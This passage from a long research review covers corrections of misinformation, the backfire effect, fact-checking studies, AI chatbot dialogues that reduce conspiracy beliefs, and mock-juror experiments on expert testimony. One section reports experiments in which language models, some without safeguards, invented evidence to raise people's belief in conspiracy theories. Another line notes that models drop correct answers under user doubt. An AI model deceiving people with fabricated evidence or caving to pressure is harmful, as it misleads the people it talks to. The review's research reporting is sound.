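Chan and Albarracin had another reason for combining the effects. Studies of corrections seemed to be missing weak results, as if researchers had left failed corrections unpublished, while studies of persistence seemed to be missing results in which little of the claim survived. The combined results looked more balanced, and they took this as a sign that combining the effects improved the analysis. But opposite biases can cancel out in a combined average and still distort each effect. Because of the missing results, the true correction effect and the true remainder may both be smaller than the published ones.

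Butler and colleagues argued that the average had misled other researchers, and counted 18 of 52 citing papers (35%) that used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and accepted only six. Their recount is too generous to the original summary, because they rejected some cases on the basis that the citing authors had called "debunking" ineffective, not "correction". The meta-analysis uses "debunking" for the combined average, but most readers would take the two words to mean the same thing. *Processing of misinformation*, for instance, describes efforts to debunk misinformation about COVID-19 and climate change as overall unsuccessful.

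Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, independently reran the original code on the original data and confirmed the main results, although the strength of the debunking effect varied with the statistical method. But Butler's group and Simmons object to the choice of what to average, and rerunning the same calculation can't test that choice.

Simmons and Butler's group are right that corrections of science misinformation change beliefs. Chan and Albarracin are right that the false claim keeps an influence about as large as that change, and that publication bias makes both estimates uncertain. Simmons advises against citing even the two averages separately, because the experiments differ so much. That is sensible advice for anyone trying to predict how well a particular correction will work.

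Chan and Albarracin also argue, less convincingly, that corrections do worse in science than elsewhere, since 0.39 is much less than the 1.14 to 1.33 of the 2017 analysis. The claims in the 2017 analysis had moved people by at least 2.41 standard deviations, so corrections had far more to undo. If the science claims moved people by roughly the sum of 0.39 and 0.34, corrections removed about half of their effect, much as they did in 2017. The sum is only a rough guide, but it gives no sign that corrections do worse in science.

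### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Courts rely on people's ability to set information aside. When a jury hears evidence that the law excludes, such as a confession that the police obtained improperly, the judge may tell the jurors to disregard it. Unlike the students with their booklets, jurors have a duty to follow the judge's instructions, and their decision affects another person's life.

Johnson and Seifert cite a 1983 experiment by Thomas Carretta and Richard Moreland as an early example of the same effect. When asked directly, participants who had heard inadmissible evidence remembered being told to disregard it, but it still influenced their judgements, compared with those of people who had never heard it. Other researchers found the same pattern when they told people to ignore information about someone else's kindness or their own performance on a task.

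Inadmissible evidence differs from a corrected falsehood because it may well be true. An improperly obtained confession can still make guilt more likely, so a juror who can't forget it has failed to follow a rule about which facts to use, but hasn't necessarily misjudged the facts. A retraction also usually gives people a reason to believe the opposite of what they heard, which a judge's instruction to disregard evidence doesn't. Some of the remaining influence in these experiments may therefore come from jurors who believe the evidence and think it would be wrong to ignore it.

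Researchers can vary the reason for excluding evidence to test whether jurors are unable to disregard it or unwilling to. If jurors set aside a confession when they learn that it was false, but not when they learn that the police broke the rules, they can revise their beliefs and are choosing not to follow the instruction in the second case. If the confession influences them equally in both cases, the residue view is a much more plausible explanation of what juries do.

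### What would settle the size of the remainder

The average remainder in the three meta-analyses ranges from 0.10 to 1.06 standard deviations. Pooling more studies of the same kind won't narrow that range much, because so many of them lack a group needed for the calculation. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read nothing about the claim, the claim alone, the claim and its correction, or the correction alone. With the first three groups, researchers could express the remainder as a share of the claim's original effect and so compare strong and weak claims fairly. The fourth would show how much of the apparent remainder comes from the correction's own mention of the claim.

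Every participant should also say how much they believe the correction, so that researchers don't mistake reasonable doubt for a failure of memory or reasoning. The experiment would need several outcome measures, since a student may mention gas cylinders when explaining the fumes but not blame them for the fire. It would also need a range of real and invented claims, only some of which explain an event.

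Such an experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a remainder of 0.39 standard deviations, and nearly 1,600 in each group for a remainder of 0.10. Johnson and Seifert had about 20 people in each group.

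## Do fact-checks change beliefs, and does the change last?

Readers of the warehouse story had no stake in what caused the fire, but fact-checks often deal with claims that people want to be true, such as a flattering statement by a politician they support. The best-known evidence that correcting such a claim can backfire is a 2010 paper by two political scientists. Larger studies since then suggest that facts do change minds, although journalists often took the 2010 paper to mean that they don't.

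### The backfire effect

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim. Half the students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim. In the first experiment, in 2005, the article quoted President George W. Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not read it. Among the other 97 students, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%.

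To explain the conservatives' response, Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue against unwelcome information bring to mind so many reasons for their own view that they end up more convinced of it. In 2006 they ran three more experiments with 197 students:

| Claim corrected | Group expected to resist | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (new wording) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
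| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |

Two of these four corrections backfired, both in small groups. The first experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the margin of error on the 32-point rise is about as large as the rise itself. However, an analysis using the full five-point scale found a statistically significant effect.

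The first experiment's wording is another problem. Students rated a long statement that Iraq had the weapons but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived. A student could accept that investigators had found no weapons and still agree with the statement, since Hussein could have hidden them. When Nyhan and Reifler asked a simpler question in 2006, the backfire disappeared. They list the new wording as one possible reason, along with the Bush administration's retreat from the weapons argument and conservatives' declining interest in the war.

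Wood and Porter looked for the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues where they thought it was most likely to appear. None of the corrections triggered it. When they had tested only 36 issues, they told Poynter that just one item, on Iraq's weapons, had backfired. They also tried a simpler wording of that item.

Nyhan now agrees with them. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and says that the 2010 paper never showed that all corrections are counterproductive. He and Reifler also worked with Wood and Porter on a study in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

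The strongest evidence against the correction view therefore does not refute it. But people can still keep a false belief after a correction, even if the correction doesn't strengthen it. In the stem cell experiment, the correction changed the beliefs of moderates and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals, the group most likely to hold the misperception.

### How far beliefs move, and for how long

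In *How to Unring the Bell*, Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy (2018) pooled 65 studies of corrections. Converted into standard deviations, the shift in beliefs was about 0.56 for health claims and 0.30 for political ones. Political claims are probably harder to correct because people's loyalties give them a reason to keep believing them, and because politicians keep repeating them. But the health and political studies also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether loyalty explains the gap.

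Rebuttals (about 0.82) also did much better than forewarnings (about 0.32). People who get a forewarning are told to be on guard before they know what they will read, and then have to find the error themselves. A rebuttal identifies the error and can also supply an alternative explanation, which made corrections of the warehouse story more effective.

The broadest test of published fact-checks comes from Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, who ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks, two of them in all four countries. These two dealt with the claims that salt water kills the coronavirus and that the world is cooling. On average, fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, whereas reading a false claim raised belief in it by less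 than 0.07. Results varied little between countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. (The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact initiated the study, according to the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, which helped to fund it.)

These figures imply that people who read both the claim and the fact-check ended up about half a point more accurate than people who read neither. In the warehouse experiments, by contrast, a retraction at best returned readers to the beliefs of people who had never seen the claim. Nobody had heard of the fire before the experiment, but many people already half-believed the falsehoods that Porter and Wood tested, so a fact-check could correct those existing beliefs. Remaining influence is a poor measure of success for claims already in circulation, because the comparison group has probably seen them too.

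Two weeks is also a short time in politics, and some effects fade sooner. The fact-checks of COVID-19 claims described earlier had little lasting effect. Nyhan gives the example of the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. In opinion polls, belief that Obama was born in the country rose after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. The polls show that even unusually strong evidence may have no lasting effect on public opinion, though they can't show whether the people who accepted the evidence later changed their minds.

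Nyhan attributes this partly to fading and partly to politicians and media who keep promoting the false claim. Fact-checks also rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. An experiment that shows every participant the correction therefore measures how fact-checks affect the people who read them, not how they affect a population.

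### Beliefs can change while attitudes stay the same

A voter who learns that a politician's claim is false may not think less of the politician, or may think less of them but still vote the same way. Researchers therefore need to measure belief in the claim, attitude to the person or policy, and behaviour separately.

Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found that fact-checks of Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign made people's factual beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters. The fact-checks did not measurably change people's opinion of him.

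Nyhan suggests several reasons for such results. People may accept a fact but blame someone else for it, or interpret it in a way that suits their politics. The attitude may also have come before the belief. If supporters believed Trump's crime figures because they liked him, correcting the figures does not change their reasons for liking him.

Policy opinions can be just as hard to change. John Sides and Jack Citrin corrected a widespread misperception about the share of immigrants in the US population, and found little effect on attitudes to immigration. But in *How Facts Backfire* (The Monkey Cage, 2010), Sides notes that corrections sometimes work better, and points to research on telling people how few Americans pay the estate tax. James Kuklinski and colleagues gave Illinois residents relevant facts about welfare, which had no effect on their opinions about welfare policy. In a second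 experiment, they asked students how much of the national budget went to welfare and immediately told them the right answer. This blunter correction did change opinions.

Nyhan and Reifler point out that several of these older results are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't check whether the facts had changed people's beliefs. If nobody believed the new figure, we wouldn't expect their policy opinions to change. The Trump study also measured belief, so it is stronger evidence that attitudes can stay the same.

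### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A published fact-check gives every reader the same argument, but people may believe the same claim for different reasons. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a language model could do better by answering each person's own reasons.

American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The study excluded participants who gave a rating below 50. The rest had three rounds of conversation with the model, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the model was instructed to argue against the theory using the participant's own account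 of it. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic.

In the results as first published, the dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. In the first, 27.4% of the treated participants ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Follow-ups with the participants in that experiment after ten days and two months found no significant change from their ratings immediately after the conversation. This result held even when the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief.

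These numbers warrant some caution. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data. They had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data, according to a summary by Meagan Phelan for the journal's publisher. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 people with complete ratings. They still report a fall in belief of about 20%, lasting two months.

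That is much longer than most fact-check experiments have followed people. The lasting change also suggests that participants weren't just agreeing to please the chatbot. But the evidence that the change lasts comes from one experiment, and most treated participants still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

### Which part of the dialogue does the work

The dialogue might have worked for reasons unrelated to its arguments. People may regard an AI system as neutral, enjoy a polite conversation or tire of arguing. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested such explanations by changing one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory.

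| Change to the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief, which halved the length | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. A model that could not use evidence still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

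A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the conversation itself mattered. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single written rebuttal tailored to the participant's reasons by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. After adjusting for the control group and starting beliefs, the single rebuttal's effect was about 79% as large as the dialogue's.

These results count against the cue view, at least as an explanation of why the dialogues succeed. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences at least half as large as the standard effect, so several of the other features may matter a little. Removing the evidence also removed the citations and precise detail, and any of the three may have made the model more convincing.

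Other experiments varied who participants thought they were talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogue worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are talking to an AI, not because of it.

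The source still has some influence. In the Costello experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, although those with low trust also shifted by more than ten points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions when they were led to see it as politically biased. Perhaps good evidence can overcome mild distrust of AI more easily than the suspicion that it favors the other political side.

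### The same method used to spread false claims

All of the evidence so far concerns rebuttals that were broadly right. An evaluator who moved 12 points towards whoever had just presented some evidence would have produced the same results. To test whether evaluators can tell true claims from false ones, a study would also need to have the same persuader argue for a falsehood and compare the results.

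In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to invent evidence either way. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories as false.

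In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The two effects did not differ significantly. Standard GPT-4o gave similar results, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. On average, then, people were not detectably more persuaded by arguments against the theories than by arguments for them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger.

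Together with *Just the Facts*, this shows that people respond to evidence and reasons much more than to stories or sympathy, as the correction view predicts. But they often can't tell good evidence from invented evidence in a conversation of about five minutes. The model can also mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

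Large changes in belief did happen more often when people heard the true side. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain part of this gap, because participants started at 55 on average and had more room to fall than to rise.

Truth had a larger advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for a conspiracy theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 when arguing against one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy theories it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and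 Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The advantage for truth in these cases came from restrictions on the persuader, not from people's ability to spot a bad argument.

The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI might have misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and finished 5.8 points below where it had started. That average shows no continued influence of the false claims, perhaps because the correction was immediate, detailed and came with a warning about the source. Because every participant was corrected, for good ethical reasons, the experiments can compare only the immediate effects of accurate and false claims. They can't show whether a false belief acquired this way would last two months, as the accurate ones did.

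Even when a correction lasts, it may do little to help a person judge other claims, as the title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) suggests.

### From belief to decisions

In the last of the four experiments, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory substantially raised belief with all three models that complied, but they raised willingness to post in its favour by less than 9 points with each model, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

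People's intentions to share a theory could also change when their beliefs didn't. The advantage of arguments against a theory was just as large among people whose own belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side. Perhaps people hesitate to repeat in public a claim they have just heard challenged. If so, a rebuttal can change behaviour without changing the belief it addresses. But the posts were imaginary, and what people say they would share isn't always what they share.

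Attitudes sometimes do change when beliefs change. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief in it, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. The result may differ from the Trump study's because the attitude depended more on the belief. Believing that a group is secretly plotting is itself a reason to dislike the group, whereas a voter can support a candidate for many reasons other than the crime figures.

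To find out whether lasting belief change affects decisions, researchers would need to track people until they make a real decision. For example, they could recruit parents who believe a false claim about a vaccine, some months before their children are due to receive it. They would randomly assign the parents to a tailored rebuttal or a conversation on another topic, measure belief right afterward and again just before the appointment, and then check the vaccination records. They should not ask the second belief question of every parent, but leave out some in each group, in case answering it affects what parents do.

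If belief had returned to its earlier level by the time of the appointment, the problem would be that the change didn't last. If belief had stayed lower but vaccination hadn't risen, the parents must have been deciding on other grounds, or their belief hadn't fallen far enough to change their decision. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vaccination from 50% to 53% would need about 4,400 parents in each group, nearly five times the whole sample of the second *Just the Facts* experiment.

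## Can jurors tell a sound attack on an expert from an unsound one?

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the people whom chatbots misled heard only one side until the researchers corrected them. Jurors usually hear both sides, because each party can cross-examine the other's expert witnesses and call its own. American courts rely on this exchange to expose weak science, but it works only if jurors lose more trust in an expert when the criticism is sound than when it isn't. Most experiments suggest that jurors make this distinction for simple flaws at best, and few have tested unsound criticism directly.

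### Why American courts rely on an opponent

In *Daubert*, two families sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, over serious birth defects. They offered eight experts to link the defects to the drug. The federal test at the time was whether scientists generally accepted an expert's methods, and the lower courts ruled against the families because their experts' methods failed it. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced that test with the screening by trial judges described earlier. It named cross-examination, opposing experts and careful instruction on the burden of proof as safeguards.

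In a doctoral dissertation, *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments*, Austin (2013) points out that an instruction on the burden of proof tells jurors how sure they must be, but not how to judge a study. That leaves cross-examination and opposing experts to help them judge it. Lawyers have great faith in cross-examination. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", a phrase Supreme Court justices have repeated.

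Weak science probably reaches juries. According to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, 91% of state judges in a national survey thought screening experts was a proper part of their job, but only 52% felt their education had prepared them for it. In one experiment, Florida judges admitted flawed studies as often as a sound one. Lawyers who read the same studies were no better at screening them, since 95% said they would try to exclude the evidence whatever its quality.

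In 2023, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence amended the rule on expert testimony to stress that a judge must find it more likely than not that an expert's methods are reliable before the jury hears the opinion. In its explanatory note, the committee warned that jurors may lack the specialised knowledge to evaluate those methods, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024).

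### Sensitivity and scepticism

Suppose jurors rate their trust in an expert from 0 to 100. The expert's study is either strong or weak, and the jurors hear it with or without a challenge. A challenge could affect them in two ways:

| | Strong study | Weak study |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 70 | 70 |
| Challenge that makes jurors sensitive | 70 | 40 |
| Challenge that makes jurors sceptical | 55 | 55 |

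Average trust falls to 55 either way, so a researcher who ignored the quality of the study couldn't tell sensitivity from scepticism. When we compare the columns, we see that sensitive jurors end up trusting the strong study 30 points more than the weak one, whereas sceptical jurors trust the two equally.

If jurors trust a whole field too much, becoming a little more sceptical of all of it brings them closer to the truth, but it also penalises the field's good experts.

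### Opposing experts

Kovera reports in *Expert Evidence* that opposing experts identified the flaws in a study when asked to testify against it, while lawyers mostly missed them. This finding does not show how jurors respond to the experts' criticism.

Levett and Kovera tested this in 2008 with a mock trial for child sexual abuse. The first expert's research was either sound, missing a control group, or confounded, meaning the groups differed in a second way that could explain the result. Jurors then heard no opposing expert, one who didn't address the research methods, or one who criticised them. Austin reports that jurors who heard an opponent sided with the opponent more often in their verdicts, however good the first expert's research was. Hearing an opponent made jurors more sceptical of the first expert but didn't help them recognise either flaw.

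Jurors did slightly better in a second experiment, in 2009. The case concerned sexual harassment, and the flawed study's only flaw was a missing control group. When the opponent discussed the methods, jurors rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one, and its presenter as more competent. But the criticism had no effect on their verdicts.

According to Kovera, when experts disagree, jurors infer that the science is unsettled and that the experts are hired guns. An opposing expert may even undo something useful that jurors have just learned. In an experiment by Brian Cutler and Steven Penrod, an expert on eyewitness memory made jurors pay more attention to how well a witness could have seen the crime. When a second expert disputed the first, jurors paid less attention to the viewing conditions and doubted the identification more.

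One format did help jurors respond to the quality of the research. In an experiment that Kovera describes for the Association for Psychological Science, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how those flaws invalidated its conclusions.

### Cross-examination about methods

Jurors notice few flaws without help. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth (2010) compared a sound study with versions that lacked a control group, contained a confound or allowed experimenter bias, which arises when researchers' expectations influence their results. Only the missing control group lowered people's ratings of the evidence. Even that finding is uncertain, because Kovera cites other experiments in which jurors missed the same flaw, or in which people who enjoy hard thinking understood it better than others.

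Lawyers could help jurors by asking about an expert's methods instead of the expert's fee and qualifications. Whether this works seems to depend on the flaw. In 1999 Kovera and colleagues found that such questions didn't help student jurors recognise poor construct validity, which means that a study doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Austin and Kovera later found that more extensive questioning did help jurors recognise a missing control group. Jurors who heard only an attack on the expert's credentials rated both the sound and flawed versions of the study highly, while jurors who heard about the methods rated the flawed version lower.

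Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera (2019) then tested less familiar flaws on 192 mock jurors, and the informed questions didn't help. Austin's dissertation gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment. The jurors watched a video of a civil trial that lasted about 75 minutes. A young man was suing a school board for negligence because it had put him in remedial classes after he scored 74 on an intelligence test in kindergarten, one point below the cut-off. The psychologist who had tested him gave evidence, and the researchers varied what the jurors learned about the test:

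- In the sound version, the psychologist had tested every child in the year and didn't know what result to expect. The test also gave very consistent results, with reliability scores of 0.90 to 0.96 out of 1.
- In the biased version, the psychologist had tested only children whom the school already thought might need remedial classes.
- In the less reliable version, the scores were 0.70 to 0.76.

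Some jurors heard a cross-examination about the psychologist's fee and honesty, and about whether anyone can measure intelligence. For others, the lawyer or the judge also asked what reliability and bias were and how they applied to this test. On a seven-point scale of scientific quality, the sound test averaged 4.52, the biased one 4.20 and the less reliable one 4.64. The added questions didn't change this pattern or affect verdicts.

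About 80% of the jurors correctly recalled whether the psychologist had known what to expect, and 77% recalled the reliability scores, so inattention can't explain the result. Most of them remembered the relevant fact but didn't treat it as a reason to trust the test less.

Even so, the experiment is weaker evidence against jurors than it first appears. Austin describes the lower reliability scores as acceptable, so jurors who didn't mark the test down for them may have been right. Each of the nine groups had only about 21 people, too few to detect a moderate benefit. Hearing the psychologist also made no detectable difference to verdicts, so there was little effect for a cross-examination to reverse.

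Chorn and Kovera suggest that a missing control group is easier to convey because laypeople are more familiar with the idea. Most people know that a result means little without something to compare it with. If a lawyer asks how many rats developed cancer without the chemical, a juror can see the problem at once. A reliability score of 0.73 takes more explaining, because the juror has to learn what the number measures, how low is too low, and how badly such a test could have misjudged the child in the case. To take experimenter bias seriously, a juror has to accept that an honest professional can distort a result without meaning to.

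Stating the consequence of a flaw may not be enough. In the informed cross-examination, the psychologist admitted that the biased test could be invalid, but the jurors still didn't adjust. The visual demonstration may have worked better because it showed them how a flaw leads to a wrong conclusion.

Attacks on an expert's character can work without such a lesson. In a 1990 experiment by Saul Kassin and colleagues, which Austin also describes, a lawyer in a mock rape trial asked a psychologist a damaging question. People rated the psychologist as less credible whether the answer was yes, the answer was no, or the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. In the last two cases, nobody had supported the accusation, so this experiment comes closest of all these to testing an unsound attack. The same tactic didn't reduce the alleged victim's credibility.

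### When jurors have to agree

Most of these researchers asked people only for their individual opinions, but real jurors also have to persuade one another. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) put 192 students into 32 juries of six and gave each jury up to half an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

The plaintiff blamed his colon cancer on exposure to industrial chemicals at work. One side's expert presented a strong study on rats, with a control group, realistic doses and peer review, while the other side's expert presented a weak study that lacked all three. The researchers varied which side had the strong study, and counted a verdict as accurate if it favored that side. Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in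 the weak study.

Jurors rated each expert's credibility on a six-point scale. The table gives the strong expert's average rating minus the weak expert's:

| Cross-examination | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay only | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Also the flaws in the weak study | 0.07 | 1.55 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws barely distinguished between the experts at first, and a large difference in their judgments appeared only after they deliberated. Salerno and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments may have found cross-examination ineffective because they left out deliberation.

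Questions about the substance also made individual jurors more confident in the accurate verdict. The size of this benefit is unclear, because the statistical model's estimate is about 4 points on a 22-point scale, but the raw averages differ by only about 1 point.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. Juries that spent a larger share of their comments on matters such as credentials and pay, rather than the science, were more likely to reach it. Still, 80% of all comments about the experts were about the science.

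Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already favoured the strong expert won others over by adding simpler reasons. For example, a juror convinced by the control group might also mention that the other expert usually testifies for companies. The pattern held only in juries that had heard about the flaws in the weak study, which fits this explanation because those jurors had a scientific case to add to. If they are right, cues unrelated to a study's quality can still help a group reach the right answer, provided the people who use them are already right. But the researchers didn't assign juries to talk about credentials, so some other difference between the juries could explain the main result. That result was also barely significant, with only 32 juries.

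A more serious limit of the experiment is that only the weak expert faced criticism of the research itself. Jurors who distrust any expert whose work a lawyer criticises would have produced the same ratings. So the result shows that a sound attack can lower trust in its target without lowering trust in the other expert, but not that jurors would have resisted an unsound attack on the strong study. The Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021) summarises an earlier experiment with 55 students that has much the same limit. Austin notes that the lawyers in that experiment also attacked the methods of only the low-quality expert.

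### Rebutting forensic evidence

Some scepticism about fingerprint evidence could be useful, because the public tends to think it infallible. *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) tested three ways for a defence expert to rebut such evidence, in a mock robbery trial with 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. One expert explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints. Another had examined the print from this case and found it unsuitable for comparison. The third gave the most direct rebuttal, concluding that the defendant couldn't have left the print.

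CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the research centre that funded the study, gives the share of participants who voted to convict. The prosecution's expert raised it from 24% to 76%, or by 52 points. The rebuttal about general error lowered it to 58%. That removed 18 of the 52 points, or about 35% of the evidence's effect. The same calculation for the other rebuttals gives:

| What jurors heard | Votes to convict | Share of the fingerprint effect removed |
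|---|---|---|
| No fingerprint evidence | 24% | – |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 0% |
| General risk of error | 58% | 35% |
| Print unsuitable for comparison | 38% | 73% |
| Defendant excluded | 32% | 85% |

This experiment includes the comparison groups that many studies of retractions lack, so it measures both how far the rebuttals moved jurors and how much influence the original testimony kept. Even the most effective rebuttal left 8 points of the original effect. This remaining effect isn't necessarily an error if jurors had reason to trust the prosecution's expert more.

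The order of the results also makes sense, because knowing that examiners sometimes make mistakes doesn't show that this examiner made one, whereas the other rebuttals dispute the match itself. But the experiment didn't vary the quality of the fingerprint evidence or the rebuttal, so it measured how much jurors changed their minds, not whether they could tell a sound rebuttal from an unsound one. A defence expert who had excluded the defendant by mistake might have reduced the effect of the fingerprint evidence just as much.

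How far jurors moved also depended on which mistake they thought was worse. After hearing that the print was unsuitable, those who thought false acquittals worse than false convictions put the chance that the defendant committed the robbery at 69% on average, compared with about 55% among the other jurors. Concern about false acquittals can justify convicting on less proof, but it doesn't make the defendant more likely to be guilty, so these jurors may have let that concern affect how they read the evidence. The difference between the groups nearly disappeared when the defence expert excluded the defendant outright.

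CSAFE adds that rebuttal testimony can produce long-term changes in jurors' attitudes, but cites no delayed test.

Cross-examination can lower trust in forensic experts too. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) tested this on jurors at a county courthouse, with a forensic dentist as the key prosecution witness. The jurors found the dentist less credible after a lawyer asked how subjective the method was and whether the dentist had been exposed to information that could have biased the result.

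The expert's own side can then try to repair the damage by asking further questions, which is called re-examination. Shooter, Scanlon and Cooper (2025), in *Juror Certainty about Firearm Evidence*, tested this online with 114 people. The expert was a firearms examiner, who compares marks on ammunition to judge whether it came from a particular gun. One group read only a judge's instruction about weighing the evidence, another read a cross-examination that cited criticism of the field, and a third read the same cross-examination and then a re-examination. Cross-examination made people less certain of the examiner's statements, and re-examination didn't restore their certainty.

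The doubt that survived the reply could be a counterpart to the continued influence effect, but people who remained doubtful may also have been reasoning well. The reply pointed out that courts routinely admit firearms evidence, which doesn't answer the criticism that the method is unreliable. A fairer test would have the examiner answer the criticism directly, for instance with studies of how often examiners make mistakes.

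### Witnesses who change their own answers

Cross-examination can also change the testimony. A witness who remembers an event correctly may drop a correct answer under pressure, as some language models do when a user doubts them. Young children seem especially likely to do this. In an experiment published in 2003 by the psychologists Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne, most five- and six-year-olds changed at least one answer when cross-examined about an event they had taken part in, and they changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

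This result bears on the testimony jurors hear, not on how well they weigh arguments, because the children weren't evaluating someone else's claim. Austin describes an experiment in which mock jurors found an eyewitness less credible, and convicted less often, when the witness was inconsistent about the culprit than when the witness was inconsistent only about the crime scene. If questioning makes an accurate child inconsistent, jurors may distrust a witness who was right the first time.

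Leading questions, which suggest their own answer, may have a better effect when the witness is less suggestible. Gary Wells and colleagues found in 1979 that mock jurors believed accurate eyewitnesses more after a leading cross-examination than after a non-leading one, and believed inaccurate eyewitnesses less. Jurors were thus more sensitive to accuracy after leading questions, although they felt less able to tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. Perhaps the accurate witnesses stuck to their accounts and jurors noticed. That clue would be much less useful with children who change their accounts whether they are right or wrong.

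### What mock trials leave open

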